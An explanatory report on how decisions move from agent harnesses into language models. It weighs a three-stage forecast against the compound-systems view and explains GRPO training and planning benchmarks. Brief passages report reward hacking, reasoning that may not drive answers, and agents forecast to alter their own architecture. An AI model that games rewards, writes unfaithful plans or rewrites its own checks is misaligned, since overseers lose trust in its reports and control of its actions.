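# Forecasting when AI models take over planning, tool use and whole roles from the code around them

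## What an AI agent consists of and what moves into the model

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, taking an action and receiving the result each time. The code that runs the loop and carries out the actions is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. In early agents, programmers put most of the decisions into the harness. They fixed the order of the steps in advance and used the model to fill in each one. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to make more of these decisions while the agent runs. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Beijing Jiaotong University, describes this change and forecasts its course in three dated stages, the last beginning in 2027. Judging such a forecast requires knowing the parts of an agent and which decisions each one makes.

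### Model, tool call, loop and harness

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of text represented as whole numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes which ones are likely to come next, and the software builds a reply one token at a time. The model's behaviour comes from its parameters (or weights), a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, calls the model stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the software sends it again.

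The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. A web page or yesterday's conversation affects the reply only if its text is in the context window.

A model also cannot open a web page. It can only write a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the details in an agreed format. For example, it might name the search tool and give the words "cardboard box wholesale". Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and puts the results into the text of the next call to the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) draws the boundary at this point, with the model proposing and the harness managing execution.

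*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that joins these pieces in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it returns a message, the turn ends. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and because the prompt grows with each one, it can outgrow the context window. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

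Everything in that account except the model is harness. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Grootendorst and a co-author wrote a teaching harness in about 600 lines of Python, though the ones people use for real work are much bigger. Grootendorst also points out that one model placed in four different open-source harnesses makes four different agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the popularity of the shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of engineering posts by the software company LangChain in early 2026.

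Writers do not yet agree on what counts as a harness or an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) reserves "harness" for systems that have a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. A script that calls a model in a fixed order has no loop, so by this definition it is neither a harness nor an agent. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls systems that run a model along predefined code paths "workflows" and systems in which the model directs its own process "agents", and it counts both as "agentic systems". Sang and colleagues treat the fixed kind as an early form of agent. The broadest sense of "harness" is all the code around the model, and it is the most convenient sense for following a decision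 as it moves between the code and the model. If the word is used this way, a pipeline is also a harness, in which human-written code fixes the order of the steps.

### One task, done twice

Suppose a small firm needs 5,000 cardboard boxes, and its buyer wants software to find three suppliers, compare their prices and write a memo.

A programmer building a pipeline for this first divides the task into steps. The code uses a template to ask the model for a search query, runs the search, and keeps the first ten results, a number the programmer chose. It asks the model to pick the three best suppliers from these results, then checks that the model returned exactly three names. (Anthropic calls this kind of check a gate, and the whole pattern prompt chaining.) Next, the code fetches each supplier's price page, asks the model to extract the unit price, and sorts the three prices. The last call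 gives the model the sorted table and a memo template, and the program then ends regardless of what the memo looks like.

Suppose the third supplier publishes no prices and asks customers to request a quote. The code has a branch for this only if the programmer foresaw it. Otherwise, the program stops with an error or produces a memo with that supplier's price missing. The model might well have suggested something sensible, such as trying a fourth supplier, but no step in the code prompts it to.

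In a plain loop, the harness sends the model the buyer's request and a list of tools (search, open a page, calculate, save a file). The model first calls the search tool. The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model then opens three suppliers' pages. The third page has no price, so the model searches for a replacement. One of the prices excludes delivery, so the model opens the delivery terms before it calculates anything. It then saves the memo and writes a short message to the buyer. That message contains no tool call, so the harness stops. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same pattern in programming, where a question may need only some reading, while a bug fix repeats the cycle many times, with each step depending on the result of the last.

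Here, "the model decides" means only that the model's output, rather than code written beforehand, determines what happens next. Under this definition, the decisions are divided as follows.

| Decision | Pipeline | Plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the steps are, and their order | Programmer, in advance | Model, one step at a time |
| Which words to search for | Model | Model |
| Which suppliers to keep | Model, from the ten results the code passes on | Model |
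| What to do about a missing price | Programmer, if he or she foresaw it | Model |
| Whether to look at delivery costs | Programmer | Model |
| When the work is finished | Code, after the last step | Model, within any limit the harness sets |
| Which tools exist and what needs permission | Programmer or user | Programmer or user |

The last row does not change. If the harness offers no email tool, the agent cannot ask the third supplier for a quote, however good the model is.

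The loop can do worse than the pipeline. The model may settle for three poor suppliers, stop too early, or report a price that no page contains. Anthropic's guide warns of higher costs and of errors that compound from step to step, and it recommends stopping conditions such as a maximum number of rounds. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable. A firm that buys the same boxes every month from suppliers with tidy price pages may be better off with the pipeline.

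### The two definitions

Sang and colleagues separate the two designs by asking where the agent's policy comes from. A policy, in the theory of reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Its usual symbol is π. In a pipeline-based agent, the model is one component, and handcrafted logic outside it directs its use:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here a is the action that the agent finally takes, θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ is the model's own policy, meaning how it responds as a result of training. The function f_pipeline is whatever people have built around the model. Its input is the whole policy rather than a single answer, since the code may call the model many times, discard some of its answers and combine the rest. In the supplier example, f_pipeline contains the cut to ten results, the sorting and the memo template.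 Sang and colleagues include prompts in f_pipeline as well as program code, so a prompt with worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step is part of the pipeline, even though the model writes the reasoning.

In a model-native agent, the core abilities (planning, tool use, memory) have moved into the parameters:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

The symbol π_agent is the policy of the whole agent, and ≡ means that the two sides are identical. The model maps a situation s directly to an action a with probability π_θ(a|s), which reads "the probability of a, given s". Training adjusts θ so that these actions do well on the task.

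No working agent meets the second definition if it is read literally. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, describe the harness as three procedures, and even the simplest agent loop needs all three. Procedure C builds the context from the current state of the work, procedure U executes the model's action and updates the state, and procedure T determines when to stop. The agent's actions therefore follow π_θ(a|C(s)) rather than π_θ(a|s), because the model receives only the context the harness gives it. The two expressions are the same only if C passes on the entire state, which becomes impossible once the files and history outgrow the context window. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) even defines a harness as a system for managing context.

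So π_agent ≡ π_θ is best read as an ideal limit, which a design approaches as f_pipeline does less. Asking which decisions the code makes and which the model makes is more useful than asking whether an agent is model-native. The answer can differ between functions within one product.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested that question experimentally. Its benchmark asks an agent to collect trade records, page by page, from a deliberately unreliable data service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean set. In the original version, the harness handled the retries, page-turning, removal of duplicates and submission. Two frontier models each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model averaged 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model all of those decisions. They also changed the scoring.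 The original scorer graded the form of a submission, so invented records would get the same mark as correct ones. The new one compared submissions with the true data.

Eight models that had been impossible to tell apart now ranged from 0.974 out of 1, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, down to zero for two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed, since under the old harness every model tied whichever scorer the researchers used. The zeros may not reflect bad decisions, because the new harness also required the model to write out the whole cleaned record set again, and a weak model can fail at that even if its decisions were sound. Even so, the original scores gave almost no information about the models, because the models had almost nothing to decide.

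Decisions move from the code into the model mainly through post-training, which follows the initial training on text and teaches the model to reason, use tools and finish tasks. This move is called internalisation. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for the attempts that end well, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make similar attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, so a model could learn to look for a fourth supplier because attempts that did so more often ended in a usable memo.

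### Capability, product and reliance

The sentence "agents took over supplier research in 2026" could describe several events. A model may have acquired the capability, meaning that it usually produces a sound memo in a test with suitable tools. A company may have released a product that gives the model those tools, with a price, a login and access to the buyer's files. Or purchasing departments may have come to rely on the product, so that nobody does the search by hand and work stalls when the service goes down. These events can be years apart, so a forecast that names a year but not the event is hard to check.

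The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar separation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor. He divides the path of AI into methods and capabilities, products, early adoption and, finally, adaptation. He gives language models as an example of a capability and AI code editors as an example of a product, and he sees a big gap between the two.

An agent can reach customers before its planning has moved into the model. According to Sang and colleagues, Google was the first to offer a "Deep Research" agent, which searches the web over many rounds and writes a report, and its early versions relied on a carefully engineered pipeline to manage the search. OpenAI's later product of the same name used a model that had learned in training to plan the research.

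Reliance seems to be the slow part at the end of 2026. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives in several industries that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company around them cannot absorb the gains. He attributes much of this to the products, which suit one person working with one AI or directing many agents, whereas organisations depend on people working together. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, found that most companies had bought access to AI tools without working out what to do next. One participant at a dinner for personnel executives had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Some banks are holding back because they might be liable if a rogue agent spends a customer's money. Peck makes an exception for software engineering, where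 she sees little question that AI has changed how people work.

Most of this is anecdote from executives and consultants, and the consultants have a service to sell. Peck does cite one set of figures, from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which show that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat among companies in the S&P 500 share index outside the seven technology giants.

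## The forecast of three stages, 2023 to 2027 and after

Sang and colleagues close their survey with a forecast of how far abilities will move from the harness into the model, and when. They say researchers look forward to agents whose abilities lie entirely inside the model, while many of the engineers who build agents believe that a working product is "90% engineering, 10% intelligence". That figure is a slogan from a LinkedIn post, not a measurement. Sang and colleagues accept the engineers' view as a fair description of agents in 2025 but predict that it will stop being true.

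### The stages

The first stage, *pipeline design*, runs from 2023 to 2025, when developers often built agents like the pipeline that looked for box suppliers.

In the *model-native transition*, from 2025 to 2027, the model increasingly drives planning, tool use and memory. The work that people hand over also shifts from fixed procedures towards "intent-driven and role-level autonomy". Intent-driven presumably means that the user states a result and the agent works out the procedure. Sang and colleagues expect existing frameworks to stay important throughout this stage, as a layer between the model and its practical use. Their examples are the code libraries LangChain and AutoGen and the commercial services AgentCore and Agent Builder, all of which are used to build agents.

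*Autonomous evolution* begins in 2027 and has no end date. Sang and colleagues expect the engineering around agents to mature into a standard, automated practice called AgentOps. It would include identity checks for agents (as the company Okta provides for people and devices), channels for communication between agents (as Twilio provides for people) and tools for tracing how an agent reached a decision. Developers could then concentrate on agents that find tasks nobody gave them, write software when it is needed and alter their own architecture.

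Much of the forecast described what had already happened by the time the survey came out in October 2025. The first stage was nearly over, and the second had begun, since according to the survey OpenAI's o1 had already learned to plan and o3 had learned when to call tools. Being right about 2023 to 2025 is therefore little evidence that the survey can predict later developments. The forecast could still be wrong about the rest of the transition and everything after it.

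Those parts are hard to score. Sang and colleagues give no probabilities, so 2027 could be their most likely year or the earliest they think possible. The years 2025 and 2027 each belong to two stages, and a word like "increasingly" fits almost any outcome. They also don't say whether they are forecasting capability, products or reliance.

The forecast's largest gap is that it does not define role-level autonomy. A workable definition is that an agent holds a continuing job and chooses what to do next, instead of finishing assigned tasks. For example, finding three box suppliers is a task, however long it takes, while the buyer's role would include noticing that boxes are running low or that the firm no longer needs boxes of that size. An agent could become excellent at such tasks by 2027 without anyone having tried it in such a role.

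### The bitter lesson

The argument for the forecast starts from a pattern in the history of AI, in which learning replaces design by hand. Experts once wrote rules for AI programs, and statistical methods later extracted such knowledge from data. People designed the filters that picked out features in images until deep learning found better features automatically. Sang and colleagues see the recent turn from supervised learning, in which a model copies labelled answers, to reinforcement learning as another case of this pattern. They say the pattern occurs because design by hand is expensive and scales badly, while computing power and data infrastructure keep improving. If the pattern holds, learning will replace the hand-designed harness next.

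The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. In the long run, he writes, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, using more computation for search (exploring many possibilities) and learning.

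The falling price of computation explains this. During a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve the result. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

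This history supports the direction of the forecast better than the dates. An observer in 1997 could not have used the argument to predict that Go would take another two decades. Some human design also survives. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Agents might keep a loop and a tool interface in the same way.

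Learning at scale also needs plentiful feedback. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that the comparison with games fits language poorly. A model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but people have to keep supplying the facts in it. Feedback is scarce for much office work too. Sang and colleagues themselves point out that rewards for open-ended research reports are hard to define, because a report's value depends on qualities such as insight. The problem is probably worse for a purchasing manager's job, since the results of a good decision may take months to appear. This is a reason to expect models to take over planning and tool use well before they take over anything close to a whole role.

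Sutton does not regard language models as a clear case of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for such learning, and that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is always possible in principle, but that in practice researchers get locked into it. He said mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

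He held to this in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, which the student newspaper, The Tech, covered in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Sutton wants agents to learn while they are in use, and proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent sets itself sub-problems, learns a way of behaving that solves each one (an option), and learns to predict where each option leads. He acknowledged that he cannot yet show OaK at large scale, because neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose their ability to learn new things. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, and the two founders call synthetic training data "a big mistake".

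So this forecast fits awkwardly with the views of Sutton, who originated the general argument behind it. The model-native agent that Sang and colleagues define learns in training and then works with fixed parameters. They count Moonshot's K2 model as progress because its makers synthesised examples of tool use on a large scale, which is the sort of data that Sutton and Javed reject. The third stage, in which agents choose their own tasks and change their architecture, is closer to what Sutton wants. But it may not depend on the success of his research programme, because an agent can change its architecture by editing the files of its own harness, without updating its parameters.

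### From compensating for the model to supporting it

Sang and colleagues also compare the development of agents with that of the web. Programmers first wrote pages by hand in HTML and CSS. Search engines and other interactive services then brought in statistical methods. Eventually cloud services standardised the underlying engineering, and AI-driven recommendation became the core value of many sites. This is a reasonable precedent for AgentOps, since firms now rent engineering that they once had to do themselves. But web servers and databases never moved inside the recommendation model, which makes the web a poor precedent for internalisation. The web's changes also took about three decades, much longer than the four years forecast for agents.

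Sang and colleagues argue that whenever a model acquires an ability, the harness around it stops making up for the lack of that ability and starts supporting its use. Older dialogue systems had separate modules for working out what the user meant, managing the conversation and producing the reply. ChatGPT did all of this in one model, and frameworks such as LangChain supplied outside data. Once o1 had learned to plan, companies offered services for training and evaluating reasoning models. Once o3 had learned to call tools, developers focused less on scripting the calls and more on standard connections between models and tools. Sang and colleagues expect a similar change in memory, with today's external databases replaced by services that synchronise an agent's memory across platforms and protect privacy.

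Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, gives an example of the first half of this change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early near the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became "dead weight".

The engineers still store the log of each session outside the context window, because it is difficult to know which details a later step will need. They also keep access tokens where code written by the model cannot reach them. Giving the model a token with narrow powers would be simpler, but that means assuming there are things the model cannot do with it, and Anthropic notes that Claude is getting smarter. By keeping tokens out of reach, the harness guards against what a capable model might do, especially if an attacker misleads it. This protection becomes more necessary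 as models improve, and neither "compensating" nor "supporting" describes it well.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes the recent history in the opposite direction, "from weights to context to harness", with memory, skills and protocols moving out of the model. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* argues that the line between model and scaffold is blurring, and that a powerful class of language models will be scaffolds in which a neural network calls itself inside a programming session. If companies sell the network and scaffold together as "the model", outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the two made a decision.

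Sang and colleagues also give a roadmap for other abilities, sorted by difficulty and progress so far. Output formatting comes early, collaboration among agents and reflection (an agent checking and correcting its own work) come in the middle, and safety and alignment come late. Of the fifteen trained methods they list for collaboration and reflection, eleven date from 2025. Some of these methods train one model to play several roles. Others record a team of agents at work and train a single model on the record, and a few let training determine how many agents there are and which ones communicate. However, it is hard to work out which agent deserves the reward when a team succeeds, and each agent's situation keeps changing because the others are learning too.

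Commercial models show small signs of progress on collaboration. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start its own subagents improved its results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs.

On this roadmap, highly autonomous agents could arrive in 2027, while safety is still a long-term problem. If safe behaviour is among the last things that models learn reliably, developers have to enforce it from outside as models take over more decisions. The harness would then be used less for planning and more for preventing unsafe actions.

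### The rival forecast: compound systems

Twenty months before the survey, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) made what seems to be the opposite forecast in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, published on a Berkeley research blog. They define a compound AI system as one that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, search systems or external tools. They predicted that these systems would remain a leading approach "even as models improve", and gave four reasons.

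First, engineering can improve results more cheaply than training can. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems in a programming contest. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers and testing each one might raise it to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but Google's AlphaCode 2 did generate up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filter them. Second, a model's training data is fixed, so something else has to fetch current information and check which files a user may see. Third, training can rarely guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a system can filter the model's output. Fourth, applications differ in how much they can spend on an answer, and a system can be cheaper or more thorough than a single call to one model.

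Progress in models could weaken the first reason most. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how inventions made around a model end up inside later ones. Prompts that asked a model to reason step by step led to o1, which OpenAI trained to reason that way. CSET expects this cycle to continue, with better models becoming parts of new systems. Its example is a self-driving car, where one network that combines data from all the sensors can replace separate networks for cameras, radar and lidar, but the car itself is still needed. The other reasons given by Zaharia and colleagues look less vulnerable to such progress. Even a smarter model needs something to fetch today's prices, needs permission to open a confidential file and costs money to run.

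Much of the conflict between the two forecasts comes from how broadly Zaharia and colleagues use the word "compound". Their list of compound systems includes ChatGPT with a web browser, even though the model decides when and how to use the browser. The plain loop that found the box suppliers would also qualify. They left open whether ordinary code or the model should hold the control logic, which is the question Sang and colleagues answer. Both groups could therefore be right if agents keep many components and the model makes most of the decisions. They disagree about cases where a developer can either script the steps or leave them to the model, and developers can find out which works better only by measuring how much the harness contributes.

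Members of the compound-systems group have since refined their position. In *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, Khattab (2025) takes Sutton's warning seriously and argues that developers can safely specify what the application must do, how to measure success and any rule that should not depend on the model following it, such as a privacy boundary. They should keep the model and its method of reasoning easy to replace. Jared Quincy Davis, another member of the group, argued in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025) that "networks of networks" can be faster, more accurate and cheaper than a single model.

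By June 2026 the argument had moved from the harness around a single model to software that manages complete agents. Zaharia, Uhlenhuth and Zumar claim in *Introducing Omnigent* that the best results no longer come from a single model in a single harness. One example is the legal AI company Harvey, which beat a frontier model on quality and cost by letting a cheaper open-source model consult a frontier one. Omnigent, made by the software company Databricks, is a "meta-harness" that runs above agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It can pause an agent after every $100 it spends, or require a person's approval before the agent publishes code if it has just downloaded a new package. In Latent Space's *Why the Frontier Ecosystem must be Open* (2026), Zaharia recalled an agent that spent $500 on a debugging job because it decided to read a lot of log files.

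Databricks sells infrastructure for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the engineering that Zaharia defends has changed since 2024. Much of it now coordinates and restrains agents that choose their own steps, which is close to the supporting role that Sang and colleagues predicted. Harrison Chase, a co-founder of LangChain, argues similarly in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, attributing agents' ability to work over long periods to careful context management as well as better models.

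### The forecast as six checkable claims

Sang and colleagues give years but no tests, so the observables below are additions to their forecast. Where a date is ambiguous, the later reading is fairer, so the claims about the transition should be judged at the end of 2027. The third stage is forecast only to begin that year, so it needs to have appeared by then but not to be in general use. Most of the observables concern agents in commercial use, because a laboratory demonstration would not show that people had changed how they build agents. The three months in the fourth claim are arbitrary, but long enough for an agent to encounter work that nobody had planned for.

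| Claim | Observable | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model drives planning and tool use | In most leading general-purpose agents, the model chooses the steps and tools, and scripting the steps instead does not improve results on varied tasks | 31 December 2027 |
| 2. The model drives memory | In most leading agents, the model decides what to store, retrieve and discard, and does at least as well as a harness that makes those decisions | 31 December 2027 |
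| 3. Frameworks stay important during the transition | The makers of LangChain, AutoGen, AgentCore and Agent Builder still develop them, and companies still run agents on them | Continuously until 31 December 2027 |
| 4. Automation reaches whole roles | A named organisation documents an agent that has held a continuing job for three months and chosen its own next work, while people reviewed results but did not assign tasks | 31 December 2027 |
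| 5. AgentOps becomes standard practice | Agents from competing companies share standards for identity, communication and tracing, and large providers sell all three as routine services | First shared standards in use by 31 December 2027; no date for maturity |
| 6. Agents begin to evolve autonomously | Agents in commercial use find and finish unassigned tasks, write the software they need for them and change their own architecture without a person designing the change | First documented cases by 31 December 2027; no date for general use |

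## How planning was trained into the model

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Symbolic planners, which search for such sequences using explicit rules, date from the early 1970s. Language models were poor at planning until recently, so some developers used a symbolic planner for planning instead.

### Plans from outside the model

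*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to a symbolic planner. One of its tests was Blocksworld, in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. A human expert first wrote the rules in a formal language called PDDL, stating when each action is possible and what it changes. GPT-4 then read a problem in English and wrote its objects, starting state and goal in PDDL. The planner searched for a solution for up to 200 seconds, and GPT-4 translated the result into English.

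GPT-4 therefore decided only how to translate the problem. People decided which actions existed and when to call the planner, and the planner chose the steps. On 20 Blocksworld tasks, the combined system found a shortest plan 90% of the time. GPT-4 alone found a shortest plan 15% of the time and a valid plan of any length 30% of the time. In one failed attempt, it moved a block onto another that already had a block on top. The translation depended on a worked example in the prompt. Without one, the combined system solved none of the tasks.

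Prompts offered a way to get a plan from the model itself. In chain-of-thought prompting, which appeared in January 2022, the prompt contains worked examples with intermediate steps, or just the words "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out steps before it answers. The model generates the content of each step within a rough format set by the prompt's author. Sang and colleagues argue that the model mostly imitates the form of the examples and may fail on problems unlike them. A single chain also has no built-in procedure for going back and trying another approach.

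Tree of thoughts, from May 2023, puts that procedure in code. The program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has them scored, often by the model itself, and continues from the best. The code controls how many branches to explore, which to keep and when to stop. This takes many more calls, and bad scores can make the program discard the right branch. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to Blocksworld, with the same limit of 200 seconds, it found valid plans for only 5% of the tasks, fewer than GPT-4 found without it.

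### Reasoning learned from results

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change its approach when one was not working. o1 could switch approaches within a single stretch of text, which Tree of thoughts had needed code to do. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

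Search outside the model was still useful. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI had a version of o1 write many candidate programs and used a separate selection strategy to choose which 50 to submit for each problem. The submissions scored 213 points, while random selection would have averaged 156.

OpenAI did not describe its training algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, began as a base model, which has had only the initial training on text. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using a required format that separated the reasoning from the answer. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it checked its work and explored alternatives more.

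The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 itself on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then combined reinforcement learning with further supervised training. The scores are now out of date, but the method showed other developers how a model could learn to plan without being shown correct plans.

Once trained, a model like R1 doesn't need outside code to divide a problem into steps. But people shape that training by choosing the problems and writing the program that checks the answers.

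### How the algorithm works

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. It works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at a question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, r_i. In the simplest case, this is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how well the attempt did relative to the group:

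   A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

4. The software adjusts the model's parameters, making the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step and ran 10,400 steps, so R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in all.

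If a model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Successes have a larger effect when they are rarer. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, while if seven had succeeded, each would have had an advantage of +0.38.

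This calculation can reinforce planning even though it has no term for it. Suppose the question is which of three suppliers can deliver 5,000 boxes most cheaply, and the model begins a quarter of its attempts by listing what it needs to find out. Attempts with a list succeed 70% of the time and the rest succeed 10% of the time, so the overall success rate is again 25%. Attempts with a list have an average advantage of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.04, while the others average about −0.35. Training therefore makes the lists more common, although nobody has labelled them as good plans.

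*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that correct reasoning has a positive average advantage in large groups of attempts if it leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof assumes that at least some attempts succeed and some fail.

The algorithm gives every step in a successful attempt the same +1.73, including pointless detours, and only repetition over many attempts separates the useful steps from the rest. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding results does not ensure that the written reasoning determines the answer. An agent may therefore write a sensible plan without relying on it.

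Much early research tried rewarding each step separately, but Sang and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an intermediate step is correct, that labels are expensive or noisy, and that models can exploit the scoring.

### Where it breaks

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest questions, from which a model has the most to learn, therefore tend to contribute nothing to training. Every advantage is also zero when all the attempts succeed, but that matters less.

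Models can also earn a reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit such judges in large-scale training. A fixed rule, such as comparing a number with the known answer, is harder to exploit but works only if such an answer exists. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), this kind of training is "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming".

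A supplier memo, like an open-ended research report, has no single correct answer to compare it with. For general requests, DeepSeek trained a neural network to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had compared. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training round, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

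### Long planning tasks in 2026

The best evidence that models can now plan without a symbolic planner comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which includes results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The researchers created 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the tasks needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the rules and the problem in PDDL and had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

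| Planner or model | Tasks solved, out of 360 | Tasks solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (symbolic planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

LLM+P used planners such as LAMA to make up for GPT-4's weakness at planning. Three years later, a language model solved more tasks than LAMA did.

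In the last column, random strings replaced the names of all objects and actions, so the models could not rely on the meanings of words like "truck". Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, and its training data may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names, so memory of familiar puzzles does not explain most of the result.

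Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1, but their experiment does not isolate that cause because the two models differ in other ways. The symbolic planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also well behind in some domains. For example, it solved 16 of the 45 planetary rover tasks, while the symbolic planner LAMA solved 34.

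These tasks give the planner every rule and the complete starting state, whereas an agent planning a trip has to discover much of this information. *DeepPlanning* (January 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, found that even the best agents sometimes left out necessary searches and missed constraints that the user had not mentioned, such as the number of seats left on a flight. They were also unreliable at checking whether a whole plan was consistent and at revising earlier choices. *TRIP-Bench* (February 2026) found similar weaknesses when a simulated traveller changed the requirements during a conversation.

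Both benchmarks predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. But the harness still mattered for such planning then. In October, *HGM-Dual* (2026) used DeepPlanning to test a method of improving the harness automatically.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

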